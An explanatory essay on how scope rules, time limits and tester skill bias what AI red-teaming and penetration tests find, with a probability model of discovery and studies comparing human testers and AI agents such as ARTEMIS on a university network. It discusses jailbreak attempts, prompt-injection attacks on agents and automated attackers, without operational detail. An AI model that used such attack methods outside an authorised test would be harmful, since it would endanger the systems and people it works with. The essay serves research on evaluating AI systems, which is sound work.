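# How Scope Rules and Tester Skill Bias What AI Red-Teaming Finds

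## Red-team exercises, penetration tests and the terms they share

An AI red-team exercise is a structured attempt to make an AI system fail or cause harm, to find its weaknesses. People, automated attackers or both act as someone who wants the system to misbehave. They might try to get bomb-making instructions out of a chatbot, or another customer's details out of a bank's assistant. The practice takes its name and much of its vocabulary from computer security, where the most similar exercise is the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses.

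*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American simulations during the Cold War used red for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to attack classified computer systems. The term's use in AI is more recent. In August 2023, thousands of people at DEF CON, a hacker conference, signed up to try to make eight language models misbehave. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, remarked soon afterwards that this was closer to stress-testing software than to what security professionals mean by red-teaming.

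### From agreeing the scope to the report

NIST, the US standards agency, divides a penetration test into four phases in its 2008 guide to security testing. During planning, before anyone touches the system, the organisation sets the rules and goals and management gives its approval. During discovery, the testers collect machine names, addresses, running services and sometimes passwords that employees have left on paper, then use databases of known vulnerabilities and their own experience to look for weaknesses. In the attack phase, they try to exploit the weaknesses they suspect. A successful exploit confirms that a weakness exists, whereas an automated scanner reports only that it may. Because an exploit often gives only a little access, the testers then return to discovery from their new position. Reporting runs alongside the other phases and ends in a document that describes the vulnerabilities,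 rates their risk and advises on repairs.

An AI red-team exercise follows roughly the same order, but less is fixed at each step. According to CSET (2025), testers may be told what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy as they go. A judge, either a person or another model, decides which outputs count as failures, and the organisers write up the result.

The AI literature tends to omit the early steps. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming, in which testers imitate a realistic adversary attacking an organisation's systems. None of the AI papers described a pre-engagement stage, in which the two sides agree the scope. Research papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private, but they are much of the evidence available to outsiders.

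### The terms, with one example

Suppose a bank wants to test a chat assistant that answers customers' questions and can look up their balances. Suppose also that the assistant has exactly ten failures, though nobody could know this in a real case. A failure is a weakness or harmful behaviour in the target, whether or not anyone finds it. The target is the particular version and configuration of the assistant that the testers get. Test copies usually differ from the live system in some way, and NIST warns that testers can miss vulnerabilities as a result.

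The bank and its two testers first agree rules of engagement, a statement of what the testers may and may not do. According to NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, the rules give the team authority to act without asking permission each time. The testers may type anything they like in English into the chat window, but must leave the software behind it alone. They are to look for leaks of customer data and for dangerous financial advice. These limits make up the scope, meaning the parts of the target, kinds of harm and kinds of attack that the exercise covers. Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions* separates scope (what to test) from rules of engagement (how to test it), while Sinha and colleagues describe rules that define the scope as well. The broader sense is more useful for AI, where banning a method can hide a whole class of failures.

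The testers have three days. That is the time box, a fixed limit on the hours, days or queries available to them.

Seven of the ten failures are reachable through the chat window in English, two are in the account-lookup software, and one appears only in Spanish. The testers report five problems. The bank accepts four and rejects the fifth, a rude remark about a competitor, as harmless. A finding is a failure that a tester found and reported and that the organisers accepted as valid, so the exercise has four findings.

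Coverage is the share of all the target's failures that the exercise finds, here four out of ten, or 40 per cent. Counting only the seven failures in scope would raise the figure to 57 per cent, but this would overstate coverage by leaving out the failures that the rules put beyond reach. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, treats a view of the model's entire "harm surface" as the main aim of the practice. Coverage is difficult to calculate in real exercises because nobody knows the total number of failures.

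The bank then hires a second pair of testers, under the same rules and for the same three days. They also produce four findings, two of which match the first pair's. Reproducibility is the degree to which a second exercise on the same target gives the same findings. Here it is middling, because the second pair found half of what the first pair did. Together the two pairs have found six of the ten. If the second pair had returned exactly the first pair's list, reproducibility would have been perfect, but coverage would have stayed at 40 per cent.

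### What changes when the target is an AI system

A flaw in ordinary software usually responds to the same input in the same way, but a language model may refuse a request many times and then comply. If a prompt makes the bank's assistant reveal a stranger's balance on one try in twenty, a tester who sends it once has a 95 per cent chance of missing the leak. A tester who sends it twenty times still has a 36 per cent chance of missing it, if the tries are independent. For this reason AI studies often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour, whereas a penetration tester would report that a vulnerability exists. Sinha and colleagues advise red teams to design for this variation, for instance with randomised testing.

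Someone also has to decide what counts as harm. Sensible people disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is hateful or its medical advice reckless, whereas a penetration tester either got into the payroll database or did not. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) call such contested risks "dissentive" and contrast them with "consentive" ones, such as leaks of private information, which they consider unacceptable in any setting. Of the 104 research papers they classified, 69 dealt with dissentive risks only, 19 with consentive risks only, 14 with both and two with neither. They concede that the distinction is less clear than these counts suggest. For example, they classify phishing messages as consentive, though a company's own security trainers write them for practice. Still, with two thirds of the papers dealing only with contested harms, the field will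 produce some findings that a different judge would have rejected.

Programmers can often close a conventional vulnerability with a small change to the code, but many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied doctored images that fool image classifiers for over a decade, with little progress on making the classifiers robust. Sinha and colleagues, who make this point, also note that conventional computing has such cases, among them Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, so the difference is one of degree. It still affects how testers count findings. If the bank blocks the prompt that leaked a balance, a reworded version may well leak it again, and testers could count that as a second finding or as a repeat of the first. Sinha and colleagues suggest treating an unpatchable weakness as a class and each specific attack as a separate vulnerability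 within it. Two reports that disagree on this will give different totals for the same behaviour.

### How much AI exercises differ

The same 2024 survey gave the first systematic account of the variety. Besides the research papers, Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises with a public record: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and the DEF CON event. For each, they asked what its purpose was, who did the testing, what access and how much time the testers had, and what the results were.

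The purposes of red-team exercises ranged from investigating a specific worry, such as risks to national security, to searching generally for "harmful" behaviour. General searches were more common, partly because developers hoped they would lead testers to explore widely. But some testers with little time kept returning to one area where harmful output was easy to produce, possibly leaving harder areas untested.

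The testers were hand-picked experts, crowds recruited online or at an event, or other language models, and each type worked under different conditions. Crowd members spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and could reach the model only through a public-style API. At the event, each person completed a single task. Experts had fewer limits and sometimes got a version of the model without its safety guardrails, while attacks by language models usually required full access to the target's internal parameters. The term "red-teaming" covers both the short crowd sessions and the six or seven months of pre-release testing inside companies that two of the case reports mention.

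Reporting was just as uneven. Organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases. In one case they released all 38,961 attacks, while in others they withheld details as too sensitive. They usually disclosed what they paid crowd workers but not what resources the expert teams used, and none gave a complete cost. Every exercise found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision against release. One possible explanation is that developers fixed the problems that mattered, but the reports often had too little detail for an outsider to tell.

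The survey's six cases come from public reports and cannot represent the whole industry, nor are they presented as doing so. Its main conclusion has held up, however. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) found similar variety across 228 exercises and methods, with time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks, and showed that the instructions shape what testers find. Formal standards are developing slowly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, a planned international specification with common definitions and methods for red-teaming, became a registered project only in April 2025.

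### Whether AI red-teaming is a kind of cyber red-teaming

One response to this disorder is to adopt the practices of the older field. Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University and several at its Software Engineering Institute, argue that AI red-teaming is a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming and that practitioners should run it as such. Their central premise is that a chatbot or a self-driving car is a model wrapped in layers of ordinary software, and an attacker will target whichever part is weakest. A team that tests only the model or only the software therefore doesn't imitate a real attacker. They add that security already has formal rules of engagement, explicit models of the attacker, agreed channels for disclosing vulnerabilities, and well-maintained tools, all of which AI red-teaming lacks. Security also adapted to the internet and cloud computing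 when they arrived. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, similarly treats the practice as a subset of software testing, a discipline with four decades of experience.

Sinha and colleagues also present the opposing view, that AI systems are fundamentally different from other software. Its proponents want separate disclosure centres and bounty schemes for AI flaws, and fear that a security template would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. The reply is that even if the systems are fundamentally different, their vulnerabilities are not, and that components that are safe individually can be unsafe together.

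That reply works well for the bank's leaking assistant. It is less convincing for a chatbot that encourages a distressed user's delusions, because no one has broken into anything. Sinha and colleagues allow for such harms by telling security teams to bring in psychologists or sociologists. This is sensible advice, but in giving it they concede that security methods alone would not find these harms.

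Majumdar and colleagues object for a different reason. They argue that red-teaming began as an exercise in critical thinking, and that attacking a finished model is only a small part of it. Their red team would start by asking whether the problem needs AI at all, then keep questioning the project through design, data, deployment and retirement. They too want AI teams to learn from security practice, so the disagreement is largely about how much red-teaming should cover. The security comparison is more useful for studying what testers find and miss, because penetration testing also has a scope, a time limit and testers of varying skill, and it has been measured for longer.

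### Two uses of the same findings

NCSC's *CHECK penetration testing*, a page from the UK's cyber security agency, likens a penetration test to a health check that catches high blood pressure while it is still treatable, which implies that the purpose is to find things to fix. UK Government's *Penetration testing*, a skill definition, instead describes the activity as a way of "gaining assurance" in a system's security, so the result supports a claim that the system is safe enough to use. The US federal control on penetration testing, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, allows for both purposes. A test can validate vulnerabilities or determine how well a system resists adversaries within stated constraints, including time, resources and skills.

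Bias in the search does limited damage to the first use. If the bank's testers are good at clever prompts but mediocre at everything else, all four findings might be of one type. The findings are still real, whatever else the testers overlooked, and the bank is better off for fixing them. Bias still does some harm, because repair money goes to the failures that were found, and easy ones may crowd out serious ones. The harm is probably greater with AI than with ordinary software, because a developer who retrains a model on a lopsided set of failures fixes it unevenly.

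The second use depends on what the testers missed. Say the bank repairs all four failures and announces that two skilled testers, working for three days, found no other way to extract customer data. The announcement is true, but it supports a claim of safety only to the extent that the testers would have found any remaining leaks. Two of the six remaining failures are in the account-lookup software, which the rules put off limits. CSET notes that red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, though people often treat its results as a guarantee. To judge the bank's announcement, a customer would need to know the rules, the testers' background and the hours they spent. Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting these details.

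## How scope, skill and time determine which failures are found

Scope, skill and time all limit what an exercise finds, but extra effort can overcome only some of those limits. A simple probability model separates their effects. It leaves out much of what testers do, so its numbers are a rough baseline to compare real exercises with.

### The chance of finding one failure

Suppose a tester works on a target for t hours. In this discovery model, the probability of finding a particular failure in that time is

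p = z(1 − exp(−rt))

The value of z is 1 if the failure is in scope and 0 if the rules put it off limits. The discovery rate, r, is the average number of times per hour that this tester would come across the failure. The probability that the tester does not come across it in t hours is exp(−rt), so the probability of coming across it at least once is 1 − exp(−rt).

Skill affects the rate r, which differs for each combination of tester and failure. For example, someone fluent in Spanish has a higher rate for a failure that appears only in Spanish than someone who knows a few phrases. In a three-day exercise with 24 working hours, a tester with a rate of 0.067 per hour has an 80 per cent chance of finding the failure and would need 15 hours on average. A tester with a rate of 0.0044 per hour has a 10 per cent chance and would need about 230 hours on average, nearly ten times the hours available.

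A team misses a failure only if every member misses it. If one tester's chance of missing it does not depend on whether the others did, the probability that they all miss it is the product of their separate probabilities. That gives the team's expected coverage, meaning the average over many repetitions of the same exercise:

expected coverage = (1/N) × Σⱼ [1 − (1 − p₁ⱼ)(1 − p₂ⱼ) … (1 − pₙⱼ)]

Here pᵢⱼ is tester i's probability of finding failure j, n is the number of testers, and N is the target's total number of failures. Two testers both find failure j with probability p₁ⱼ × p₂ⱼ, so the number of findings they share is, on average:

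expected overlap = Σⱼ p₁ⱼp₂ⱼ

### A target with twenty failures

Suppose a target has 20 failures, and the rules exclude five of them. Of the 15 in scope, three are obvious, and each tester has a 0.8 probability of finding any given one within the time box. The other 12 are obscure, and the probability for each is 0.1. The testers are equally skilled, and the judge accepts everything they report.

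One tester expects 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 obvious findings and 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 obscure ones, or 3.6 in all. Larger teams do better, but not in proportion to their size:

| Testers | Obvious findings (of 3) | Obscure findings (of 12) | Total | Coverage of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 3.60 | 18% |
| 2 | 2.88 | 2.28 | 5.16 | 26% |
| 3 | 2.98 | 3.25 | 6.23 | 31% |
| 10 | 3.00 | 7.82 | 10.82 | 54% |
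| No limit | 3 | 12 | 15 | 75% |

The second tester adds 1.6 findings, and the tenth adds less than half a finding. The total cannot exceed 15, however many testers are added, because z is 0 for the other five failures.

The findings are also a poor sample of the failures. Obvious failures are 15 per cent of the total but two thirds of what one tester finds, so a developer who took the tester's report as representative would badly misjudge the failures that remained.

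In the example, two testers share 2.04 of their 5.2 combined findings, and 1.92 of those shared findings are obvious failures. Agreement between testers is therefore weak evidence that they have found most of the failures. The overlap of about 40 per cent is low but realistic for automated testers. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), a study of AI systems that search code for vulnerabilities, ran each configuration twice and found overlaps between 35 and 83 per cent, depending on the model.

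If the organisers lift the exclusion and the five extra failures are obscure, one tester gains only half a finding, while ten testers gain 3.3. A narrow scope therefore loses few findings when the test is too small to find much anyway, and more as the effort grows. If the five are obvious, however, even a single tester gains four findings, which more than doubles the original result.

### More hours, more testers or different testers

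A tester who works twice as long misses a failure with probability exp(−2rt). This equals exp(−rt) × exp(−rt), the probability that two identical testers both miss it in the original time. In the model, the expected number of findings is therefore 5.2 whether one person works for six days or two identical people work for three days each. Doubling a tester's discovery rate for every failure has the same effect as doubling their time.

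A second tester adds more if their blind spots differ from the first tester's. Suppose the second tester would also find 3.6 failures on average working alone, but finds a different three obvious and has a 0.1 probability of finding each of the other 12. Six failures are then obvious to one of the two testers, and the pair finds 6.6 on average, more than three identical testers would.

This advantage does not depend on the numbers chosen. Write a and b for the probabilities that methods A and B miss a given failure. Two runs of A both miss it with probability a², two runs of B with b², and one run of each with ab. Since (a − b)² cannot be negative, ab is never larger than the average of a² and b². Averaged over all failures, a mixed pair therefore misses no more than the two same-method pairs do on average. It follows that if two runs of A work as well as two runs of B, one run of each works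 better than either, as Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment on simulated railway signalling programs, each containing eight planted faults. Of the 63 students whose results counted, 27 read the code and 36 ran tests on it. In one program, the code readers missed one fault 15 per cent of the time, while the students running tests missed it 94 per cent of the time. For another fault, the figures were 81 and 28 per cent. From these rates, the researchers calculated that two code readers would leave 25.3 per cent of the faults undetected and two people running tests would leave 32.9 per cent, but one of each would leave only 17.9 per cent. A mixed pair also left the fewest faults undetected in the other program, but the benefit was smaller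 because both methods tended to do poorly on the same faults.

The same pattern appears with AI systems that look for software flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested how many of 95 known vulnerabilities such systems could rediscover. Four passes by the strongest model found 65, while one pass by each of the four leading models found an expected 68. The gain is small, but three of the four passes in the mixed set came from weaker models.

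Variety can come from one tester working in different ways. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write tests to expose bugs, combining configurations added 46 bugs to the reliable total. Running a single model with two different sets of instructions added 30 of these, and bringing in other models added 16. An organiser who cannot hire a second kind of tester may still find many more failures by giving the first one different instructions.

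A high average success rate can hide this narrowness. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI's automated attacker, also called GPT-Red, succeeded more often on average than human red-teamers, but that humans may still find classes of attack it misses. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on attacks that plant instructions in the material an AI agent reads, recommends reporting coverage alongside attack success rate because automated attackers tend to settle on a few strategies. In the model's terms, such an attacker has very high rates for some failures and near-zero rates for the rest.

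### From usability problems to species of bug

The model has a well-known predecessor in research on user interfaces. Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, wanted to know how many people a company needs to find most of what is wrong with an interface. They used the formula

Found(i) = N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ)

where i is the number of people, N is the number of problems and λ is the probability that one person reveals the average problem. This is the team formula above with everything in scope and the same p for every tester and every failure. They fitted it to 11 studies, five with users trying out a system and six with evaluators inspecting one. The curves matched the data closely, with λ between 0.12 and 0.58.

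One of those studies isolates the effect of skill, because three groups inspected the same telephone banking system. The fitted λ was 0.21 for non-specialists, 0.38 for usability specialists and 0.58 for usability specialists who were also experts in that kind of interface. The fitted curves predict that three non-specialists would find about six problems and three people with both kinds of expertise about 15. The non-specialists' curve levelled off at 12 problems, although the study had identified 16, so their results alone would have made the interface look better than it was.

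Giving every failure the same probability makes the formula overestimate how many failures large teams find. The average probability for the 15 in-scope failures in the earlier example is 0.24. With that figure, the formula predicts that ten testers will find 14.0 failures, but the correct number is 10.8. Nielsen and Landauer defended a single rate by arguing that random processes with different rates add up to another process of the same kind. That holds if every encounter with a failure is counted, but only the first encounter with each failure is a discovery. Testers soon find the easy failures, and meeting them again adds nothing to the count.

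In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) dropped the assumption of equal difficulty. He compared fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks, to ecologists catching insects in a rainforest. Each input is a specimen, and each distinct behaviour of the program is a species. Some species are common and others very rare. The comparison lets software testers use statistical methods that ecologists have developed over decades, including ways to estimate how many species remain uncaught.

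Böhme distinguishes a fuzzer's effectiveness, the number of species (such as distinct paths through the code) it could ever reach, from its efficiency, the number it discovers per input. In one trial, he ran a popular fuzzer on an image-processing library for a week. It generated 973 million inputs and followed 5,392 distinct paths, an estimated 99.7 per cent of those it could reach, without causing a crash. The estimate covers only inputs that this fuzzer can generate.

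The limit on what a tester can find can therefore be lower than the scope allows. A tester whose rate of finding a particular failure is zero will never find it, just as if the rules had forbidden the search. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave several AI agents the same 12 targets and the same budget. An agent running the model Grok found 18 new bugs in the first third of its budget, 6 in the second and 1 in the last. An agent running another model, Sol, found 116 bugs in the same targets at about the same cost, so Grok had missed at least 91. Grok's finds declined because it had nearly exhausted the bugs it could find, not because few bugs remained.

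An undated Microsoft post, *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve*, draws a similar lesson from experience. A sophisticated fuzzer may stop finding bugs after many millions of attempts, and a new five-line fuzzer may then find many more. The post concludes that the chance of discovery depends more on the fuzzer than on the product, and recommends running two fuzzers for a month rather than one for two months. It offers no controlled comparison, but the recommendation agrees with the proof by Littlewood and colleagues.

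Even below the ceiling, progress can be very slow. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed campaigns on almost 300 programs and found that each additional bug within a fixed time required exponentially more machines, while finding the same bugs in half the time required only twice as many. The second result was built into their method, which simulated extra machines by dividing the recorded times. The first was not, and the discovery model predicts it when failures range from very easy to extremely hard to find. If their discovery rates are spread evenly across many orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort finds roughly the same number of new failures.

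### When testers miss the same failures

The team formula assumes that testers miss any given failure independently of one another, but not that all failures are equally hard to find. The difference matters when interpreting data. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight AI reviewers 265 real code changes, each of which had introduced a vulnerability. The reviewers individually found between 32.5 and 78.1 per cent of the flaws, and the four best each found about three quarters. Together, the eight left 23 flaws unfound, when less than one would be expected if all the flaws were equally hard to find and the misses were independent.

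Differences in difficulty could explain this. Seven of the eight reviewers found at least nine in ten of the flaws that nearly all the others found. Of the flaws that few others found, the best four reviewers found about half and the rest found at most one in five. But a shared blind spot, such as a technique missing from every reviewer's training, could also leave many flaws that nobody finds, so counting those flaws does not distinguish the two explanations.

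The explanation matters a lot to an organiser deciding how many testers to hire. Suppose all the testers in the 20-failure example took the same course, which prepares them for six of the 12 obscure failures. Each tester then has a 0.2 chance of finding each of those six and no chance of finding the other six. One tester still expects 3.6 findings, so a small trial would reveal nothing unusual. But ten testers now expect 8.4 findings instead of 10.8, and no number of testers can find more than nine. The next section covers measurements of how far human penetration testers share such blind spots.

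Yang and colleagues also identified a step that the formula omits. In 68 per cent of the misses, the reviewer had reported something in a file that contained the flaw but blamed the wrong mechanism, so the judge gave no credit. Nielsen and Landauer noted a similar gap in user testing, where a user has to run into a problem and the experimenter has to notice it. The discovery rate covers coming across the failure, recognising it and describing it well enough for a judge to accept, so two testers with the same r may be weak at different steps.

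### When the list of failures keeps growing

The worked example has exactly 20 failures, but a real target may have no definite number, because the total can depend on how long one waits. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 software projects at the start of 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. They estimated from the pace of repairs that maintainers would fix between 5,200 and 5,900 of the bugs present at the start within five years, and between 7,200 and 9,400 within ten.

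Which failures are found also depends on who is looking. The best AI agent in the study rediscovered only 20.8 per cent of the maintainers' bugs. But a panel of AI judges checked a sample of the agents' findings that were not on the maintainers' list and confirmed 84 per cent of them as real. The agents reported more faulty arithmetic and comparisons, while the maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle some kinds of input. Either group would score poorly if its coverage were measured against the other's list.

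With AI systems, the list can change during the test. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) let developers decide as testing proceeds whether a failure is new. One of their definitions counts a failure as new if existing fixes would not have prevented it. Under that definition, many later discoveries count as repeats after a broad fix but are each counted separately after a narrow one. Sinha and colleagues' classes of attack address the same counting problem.

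Li and colleagues estimate how likely the next task in real use is to produce a failure unlike any seen so far, which doesn't require knowing the total number of possible failures. However large that total is, the probability can only fall as testers see more failures. The measure suits ordinary mishaps because it gives common failures more weight than rare ones. It is less suitable for deliberate attacks, since an attacker who learns of a one-in-a-million failure will trigger it on purpose.

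### When discovery rates change

The last assumption is that a tester finds each failure at a constant rate. This holds well when a machine makes many independent attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated attempts to make AI models answer 159 harmful requests. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is the discovery formula with attempts in place of hours. The results for individual requests followed that curve.

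The average success rate over all the requests rose much more slowly towards 100 per cent, with a shortfall roughly proportional to k⁻ᵇ, where k is the number of attempts and b is a constant. If b were 0.5, for example, an attacker would need four times as many attempts to halve the shortfall. Schaeffer and colleagues traced this slow rise to a small share of requests on which a single attempt almost never worked. The exception, a small model called Llama 3 8B, supports their explanation. Attacks on it succeeded for every request within the available attempts, and the average rose faster than it did for the other models.

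Testers who learn from their results do not have constant rates. The fuzzer in the trial on the image library keeps inputs that reach new code and builds on them. After ten minutes, it had run 70.5 per cent of the program's statements. Böhme's formula predicted 71.7 per cent at 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3 per cent. He argues that such jumps shrink as a campaign goes on, and his later predictions were mostly accurate to within one percentage point.

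AI agents can still show a late jump in new findings. If each failure's chance of being found per unit of time stays constant, the expected number of new findings in each equal slice of time can only fall. In the Windows study, Sol found 51 bugs in the first third of its budget, 22 in the second and 43 in the last. Chance may explain part of the rebound, but an agent that had learned something useful about its targets would produce the same pattern.

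Doubling a tester's time is not equivalent to adding an identical tester when the rate at which a tester finds failures changes over time. In a penetration test, where one exploit can open the way to the next, a single team with six days can follow the chain further than two separate teams with three days each. But a tester who keeps repeating one productive kind of attack gains little from extra days, so adding a second tester is more useful.

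## How much penetration testers differ on the same target

Under the discovery model, testers would be expected to find the same few obvious failures but differ in which others they find. Checking this requires several testers to work separately on the same target. Organisations seldom pay for the same penetration test twice, so researchers have had to arrange the comparisons themselves, on targets ranging from a university network to a single login form.

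### Ten professionals on one university network

The most realistic comparison is the Stanford-led study *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which recruited ten professionals to attack the computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets, seven of which anyone could reach from the internet. Each tester received $2,000, a student-level account and a virtual machine with common hacking tools, and had about ten hours of working time within four days of access. The rules banned destructive actions and listed the addresses in scope. Otherwise, the researchers told the testers to work as they normally would for a client.

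All ten testers found at least one critical vulnerability, meaning one that gave them system or administrator access to a machine, but their valid findings ranged from 3 to 13 each. Together they found 49 different vulnerabilities, only two of which were found by most testers. Eight testers noticed that they could take over Windows machines through TinyPilot, a device for operating a computer from a web browser, because it asked for no password. Six found a Dell management server, which administrators use to control a machine remotely, that still accepted its factory password. Most of the other vulnerabilities were found by only one or two testers.

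The testers' findings overlapped little. In the study's results table, the ten testers' valid findings add up to 69, so each of the 49 vulnerabilities was found by an average of about 1.4 testers (69/49). Without the two vulnerabilities found most often, the average falls to about 1.2 (55/47), and at least 39 of the 49 must have been found by only one tester. Two testers picked at random would have had about one finding in common, out of roughly seven each.

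Even the two testers with 13 findings each did very different work. Nine of one tester's findings were outdated software with publicly known flaws. The other's included badly set file permissions and an attack through a fake printer, which scored much higher for technical complexity. Judging by the titles in the study's appendix, the two lists share no vulnerabilities. A client who hired only one of them would have received a long report that gave no indication of what the other would have found.

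Lin and colleagues found no correlation between active time and success, but they measured active time by typing. Their screen recordings showed some testers starting a scan and coming back later for the results, while others worked by hand as their scans ran. One of the two testers with 13 findings had also studied the public part of the network at length before receiving the virtual machine. The result is therefore better evidence about typing time than about whether extra days would help.

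Lin and colleagues, who presented the work at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, acknowledge that ten people are too few for meaningful statistical tests. They also note that the test was shorter than most, which last one to two weeks, and that the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. The size of the network probably affected the overlap in findings most, because two good testers can easily spend ten hours in different parts of it. Their findings would presumably have overlapped more on a smaller target or with more time.

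### The server that browsers would not load

The researchers also ran AI agents on the network, including their own, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model hands tasks to sub-agents and a separate module checks what they report. One version of ARTEMIS reported 11 findings, nine of them valid. It came second under the study's scoring, which rewarded technical complexity as well as severity, but would have been third by number of valid findings. The underlying models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about current agents, but what the humans and ARTEMIS each missed is still informative.

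The network contained an older Dell management server whose encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load its login page. According to Lin and colleagues, no human exploited it, because the testers gave up when their browsers failed. Both versions of ARTEMIS worked from the command line, set their download tool to skip the certificate check, and got in. Six of the ten people had broken into a newer server of the same kind, so lack of knowledge does not explain the miss. The testers shared a habit of working through a browser, and hiring more testers with that habit would not have helped.

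According to the appendix, however, one human found factory passwords on an iDRAC6, a model of Dell server that ARTEMIS also reported. The blind spot may therefore have covered only one machine, not every server of that age.

ARTEMIS had the opposite weakness. It operated graphical interfaces poorly, so it missed the TinyPilot takeover that eight humans found. It looked up known flaws in the TinyPilot software, reported some minor misconfigurations and moved on. One human and one agent together could have avoided both failures, which is the advantage of mixed methods that Littlewood and colleagues proved. Some of the agent's other findings, such as open settings on a smart-lighting controller and a room alarm, do not appear in the humans' lists.

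### Failing to notice a weakness

A tester may miss a weakness because they lack the skill to exploit it or because they never notice it. Lin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by giving the ARTEMIS agent hints about four vulnerabilities that humans had found and it had missed. The hints had five levels, from a detailed hint down to just the name of the machine, and the agent had up to two hours with each. It exploited all four vulnerabilities at least once. It sent forged email through a university mail server with any of the three most detailed hints, but not with the two vaguest. It exploited a database flaw in a login page only with the most detailed hint.

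The researchers concluded that the agent's main difficulty was recognising a promising pattern, since it could carry out the attack once it knew where to look. With vague hints, it often reported less serious flaws on the same machine and never reached the intended one. That conclusion is reasonable, but the trials included only one attempt at each hint level. For one vulnerability, the agent succeeded with the fullest hint and a weak one but failed with the hint in between, so chance played a part. A hint also narrows the search from 8,000 machines to one, which makes the task far easier than the original test.

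One of the strongest human testers saw a directory server in the first scan results, noted that it was worth investigating later, and never went back. Other testers reported a vulnerability there. ARTEMIS was less prone to forgetting leads because it could send a sub-agent to examine each one immediately.

Experiments on code review suggest that people find more vulnerabilities when they are told to look for them. In an experiment described in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), developers often missed a common and easily detected vulnerability, but many more identified it when told that the code contained one. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) found that asking reviewers to focus on security raised the odds of detection eightfold. Penetration testers already focus on security, so a general reminder would help them less, but they may still need a prompt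 about the particular kind of weakness they tend to overlook.

### Freelancers, students and code reviewers

When testers examine a large network, it is hard to tell whether they disagreed or searched in different places. A small target reduces that problem. The blog post *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* describes an experiment with a single login form in which its author had planted two bugs. In one, the server sent a token that would grant administrator access but misspelled the instruction to store it, so browsers ignored it. A tester who read the raw response could set the token by hand. In the other, the response contained a scrambled database query with a fixed password in it, which looked like a standard piece of attack text.

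The author hired seven freelancers for $20 to $400 each. The $400 tester found the misspelled instruction. A $40 tester got in with the hidden password but wrongly reported it as a SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through a form. Nobody found both bugs, and five testers found neither. Several reports were mostly output from automated scanners, and two testers boasted of breaking into a login service the author had set up as a decoy.

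The author planted the bugs, so the number of important ones is known, which is rare. The best testers found half of them. But the author deliberately chose bugs that automated tools would miss, so testers who relied on those tools were bound to do badly. Results from seven people working at a fraction of the usual price are also little evidence of how established firms would perform. The more useful finding is that the two successful testers found different bugs, even though the target was only one form.

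Student testers provide a much larger sample. *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (Elder, Shu et al., 2021) describes a university course in which students each spent three hours looking for vulnerabilities in OpenMRS, a medical records system in active use. The 63 students who agreed to share their results submitted more than 450 reports. Removing false alarms and duplicates left 191 vulnerabilities of 28 types. A follow-up paper, *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan et al., 2022), revised the figures to 484 reports and 185 vulnerabilities. By then, the OpenMRS developers had failed to reproduce five vulnerabilities, and students helping with repairs had merged three that came from one shared search function.

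The revised figures average about 2.6 reports per vulnerability, from 63 people. This is only a rough estimate of how many people found each one, because some reports were false and others described several vulnerabilities. Still, most students must have missed most of what their classmates found, even though they had taken the same course and worked on identical copies of the system.

The exercise was not designed to measure agreement. Some teams seem to have divided the system among their members, which would reduce the overlap. The students were also beginners, with a median of one year in the software industry, and only eight of the 59 who answered a survey had taken an earlier course in security or privacy. Their results support the general pattern that testers differ widely, but the exact ratio would not carry over to professionals.

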